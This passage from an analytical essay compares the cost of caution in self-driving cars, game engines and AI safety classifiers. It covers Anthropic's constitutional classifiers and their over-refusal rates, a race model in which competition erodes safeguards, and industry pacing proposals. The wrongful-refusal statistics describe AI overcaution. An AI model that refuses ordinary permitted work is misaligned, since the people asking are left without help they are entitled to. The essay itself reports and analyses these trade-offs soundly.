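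Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by crossing first at 1 and a collision at −10,000. Crossing first is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. A driver who might be looking at a phone is too risky, but a reliable self-driving car with enough room to brake might be safe enough. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball explains that the pedestrian knows the car will be sober, attentive and law-abiding. The pedestrian can then cross every time, and the car loses time at every busy crossing. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also predicts that this disadvantage could slow the adoption of self-driving cars.

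The argument depends on pedestrians being able to recognise a self-driving car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that this may not be possible while most cars still have human drivers. The argument is also a prediction from a model rather than a measurement of how often people step in front of such cars.

This exploit targets the caution itself, unlike the ring attack on KataGo. The car loses time even when its assessment of the situation is correct. A pedestrian can do this without training, just by knowing that the car will stop. Passive play in Go could give away points in a similar way, but an opponent would still have to turn those points into a win.

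### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars were known for being extremely polite, but Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company needed this change to expand in San Francisco, where traffic is heavy.

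One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She now uses them there and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. Ludwick said that although a car should not cross a double yellow line, Waymo's cars now do so to get round a stopped delivery truck rather than block traffic.

Other changes look less desirable. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, and a resident repeated a friend's account of a car rolling through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. It also announced a voluntary software recall over their behaviour near school buses, according to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style*, though the recall may be unrelated to the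 new style. Hawkins (2026) points out in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that a software fix has not always solved the problem.

Waymo's overall safety figures remain good. When Bindley's article appeared, the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a later company figure of 95%. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, produced an independent estimate over about 50 million miles of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) warns that crash data for self-driving cars are harder to sort through than data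 for human drivers, which complicates the comparison.

Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the crash rate per mile fell and that most of the crashes were minor.

These figures compare Waymo's cars with people, not with the earlier, more passive version, so they don't isolate the effect of assertive driving. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, 50 million miles contain only about 64 crashes, with a margin of roughly 16 either way. A 10% increase caused by the new style would be too small to detect. Waymo would have to drive more than 600 million miles with each version for such an increase to equal two standard errors. The data do show that the less cautious cars have not become as dangerous as human drivers.

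Waymo therefore reduced a kind of caution that made its service worse, and it cited growth and traffic flow as its reasons, not pressure from a rival. The change was an adjustment for ordinary road users, so it is more like lowering k in a program that plays too passively than removing a defence against a trained adversary.

### A safeguard that became cheaper

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published the drawbacks of one of its safeguards, constitutional classifiers, in unusual detail. These are additional models that check conversations and block dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not discuss.

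*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. That version also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones. The paper presented these increases as practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the same increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

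Their first improvement replaced separate checks of the user's messages and the model's answers with a single classifier that read them together. This gave better protection but needed about 50% more computation than the first version.

They then split the work into two stages, with a small classifier screening every conversation and a larger one checking only the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. If the large classifier uses three times as much compute as the small one, checking everything with it takes 3 units per conversation, while the two-stage system takes 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier, because flagged conversations go to the larger one instead of being refused. Together with newer models and other efficiency gains, the two-stage design cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

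For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the language model already computes while writing its answer. This reduced the system's compute to less than a fortieth of what the single large classifier needed.

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
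| Wrongful refusals per million harmless conversations | 3,800 | 500 |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two versions guarded different Claude models, so the comparison is approximate. Anthropic also found the successor harder to defeat in tests with human attackers, so weaker protection does not explain its lower percentages.

A developer who judged the safeguard only by its initial drawbacks might have abandoned it. Anthropic had a reason to keep working on it because its own safety policy required this kind of protection for its more capable models. Stockfish's acceptance tests give contributors no similar reason to persist.

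Classifiers and defences for game programs both face people who deliberately look for weaknesses. But a classifier is separate from the model and decides whether to block an answer, whereas a cautious search changes which move the program chooses. A Go program can't refuse to play a dangerous position, though it could still use the two-stage design, running a fast test on every position and a slower check for misjudged groups only when the test flags a problem.

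### A model of a race that rewards cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that competition leads developers to drop safeguards that slow them down. In the model, n teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down.

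The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of finishing first rises by d/µ. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains d × s × e / µ. In return, it adds d to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

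s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each has a one-in-five chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of success if it does, so its average payoff is 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would still finish first a fifth of the time, and its average payoff would be 0.20. All five would prefer this, but none can rely on it, because a team gains by cutting its precautions while the others keep theirs.

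Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

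Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival must also cut safety to stay ahead. AI companies are closer to this public case because they publish test results for their models.

The formula c − s assumes that every precaution slows the team down, which is not always true in game search, as KataGo's lower-bound rule shows. In the model, a disaster caused by the winner also harms everyone. A Go program's loss to an adversary does not harm rival developers, so they have much less reason to agree on a common standard.

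### What could keep safeguards in place

Liability is missing from the model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster also pays a penalty L that the other teams do not pay. The same calculation then gives

s = (µ × (1 + L) / n + L) / (e + L)

With five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 and L = 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. A penalty as large as the value of success therefore removes most of the incentive to cut precautions. The penalty works only if a court can identify the responsible company and the company can pay. After the largest disasters, there might be no company left to sue and not enough money to compensate anyone.

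Liability has already influenced plans for cars. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving vehicles, and argues that they would have to design them to avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists. This counters the commercial pressure for assertive driving. Insurers can also encourage caution through their prices, and Sellers, in *Robotaxi hooligans*, expects underwriters and claims handlers to watch Waymo's new driving style closely.

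A regulator could have an even more direct effect by legally holding all five teams to s = 0.9. Each would keep its one-in-five chance of winning, and the risk would again be 10%. A reader in the discussion thread *AI arms race* suggested adding a regulator to the model. The thread also contains the objection that a team may need some safety just to make its system work in the real world. That objection is stronger when customers pay for reliability. An airline or a hospital may prefer a slightly weaker system that rarely fails, and a taxi company with a bad crash record could lose passengers and its permission to operate.

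Companies can also limit what they lose to caution by using it only where the stakes are high. The classifiers cover only a few very dangerous subjects and give most conversations only the check that uses little compute. A self-driving car can take more risk when passing a parked truck than when driving near a school.

However, buyers can reward only the reliability they can see. Waymo passengers notice a slow trip immediately, but detecting a small change in the rate of serious crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Chatbot buyers notice refusals but rarely learn that a classifier stopped an attack. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve protection against frequent, visible failures than against rare ones, unless someone else measures the rare ones.

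### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also used the logic of the race model in the announcement, warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also told reporters that the change reflected "heightened competition"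 and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company named competition as a reason. But its explanation may be incomplete, and the risk of falling behind rivals is a convenient reason to give for weakening any expensive commitment.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection and still promises to maintain its defences against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers. Anthropic says it had introduced these at "reasonable costs". It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective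 safeguards if the cost is similar. Competition therefore led Anthropic to drop an open-ended commitment but keep safeguards whose costs were known and moderate.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. They also report Anthropic's concern that the policy discouraged honest measurement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

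After Anthropic published the first version of its policy, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Williams and Freund worry that some of those companies will now use Anthropic's change to the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A pledge to pause is very different from a caution coefficient in a search. The pledge governs when a company may build or release a model, and nobody can play a match to measure its drawbacks. A game developer can try k = 5 overnight and undo it the next day, but a company that pauses for six months may permanently lose customers and staff.

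### Asking for rules that bind everyone

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking governments to help them slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. Anthropic's chief executive had started the push with an essay, and he published more detailed proposals in November.

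*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The law would also let governments help set the pace of development. To limit how quickly AI can improve itself, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

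Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are an executive's claims about his own company, and he does not measure how strong the effect is.

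Anthropic's own conduct gives some support to both sides. It adopted a waiting period without a law requiring one, but only for 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors, as the company had gone public earlier that month. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues. A company under commercial pressure can evidently show some restraint, though Anthropic showed much less than its chief executive thinks necessary.

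*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had objected in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. The six-week delay shows he is right about small slowdowns. The race model is a counterargument for large ones, because a team that slows down alone mainly improves its rivals' chances.

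In November, Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning that the requirements are fixed costs that large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. If assessments and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

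Some people who want regulation have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Anthropic design the response while it is winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, warns against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The objection is stronger for audits than for the waiting period. A wait hurts the leading company at least as much as anyone else, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it immediately. Whether the audits would shut out small companies depends mainly on which models legally count as frontier. If the threshold is high enough, makers of small custom models would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay,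 the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.
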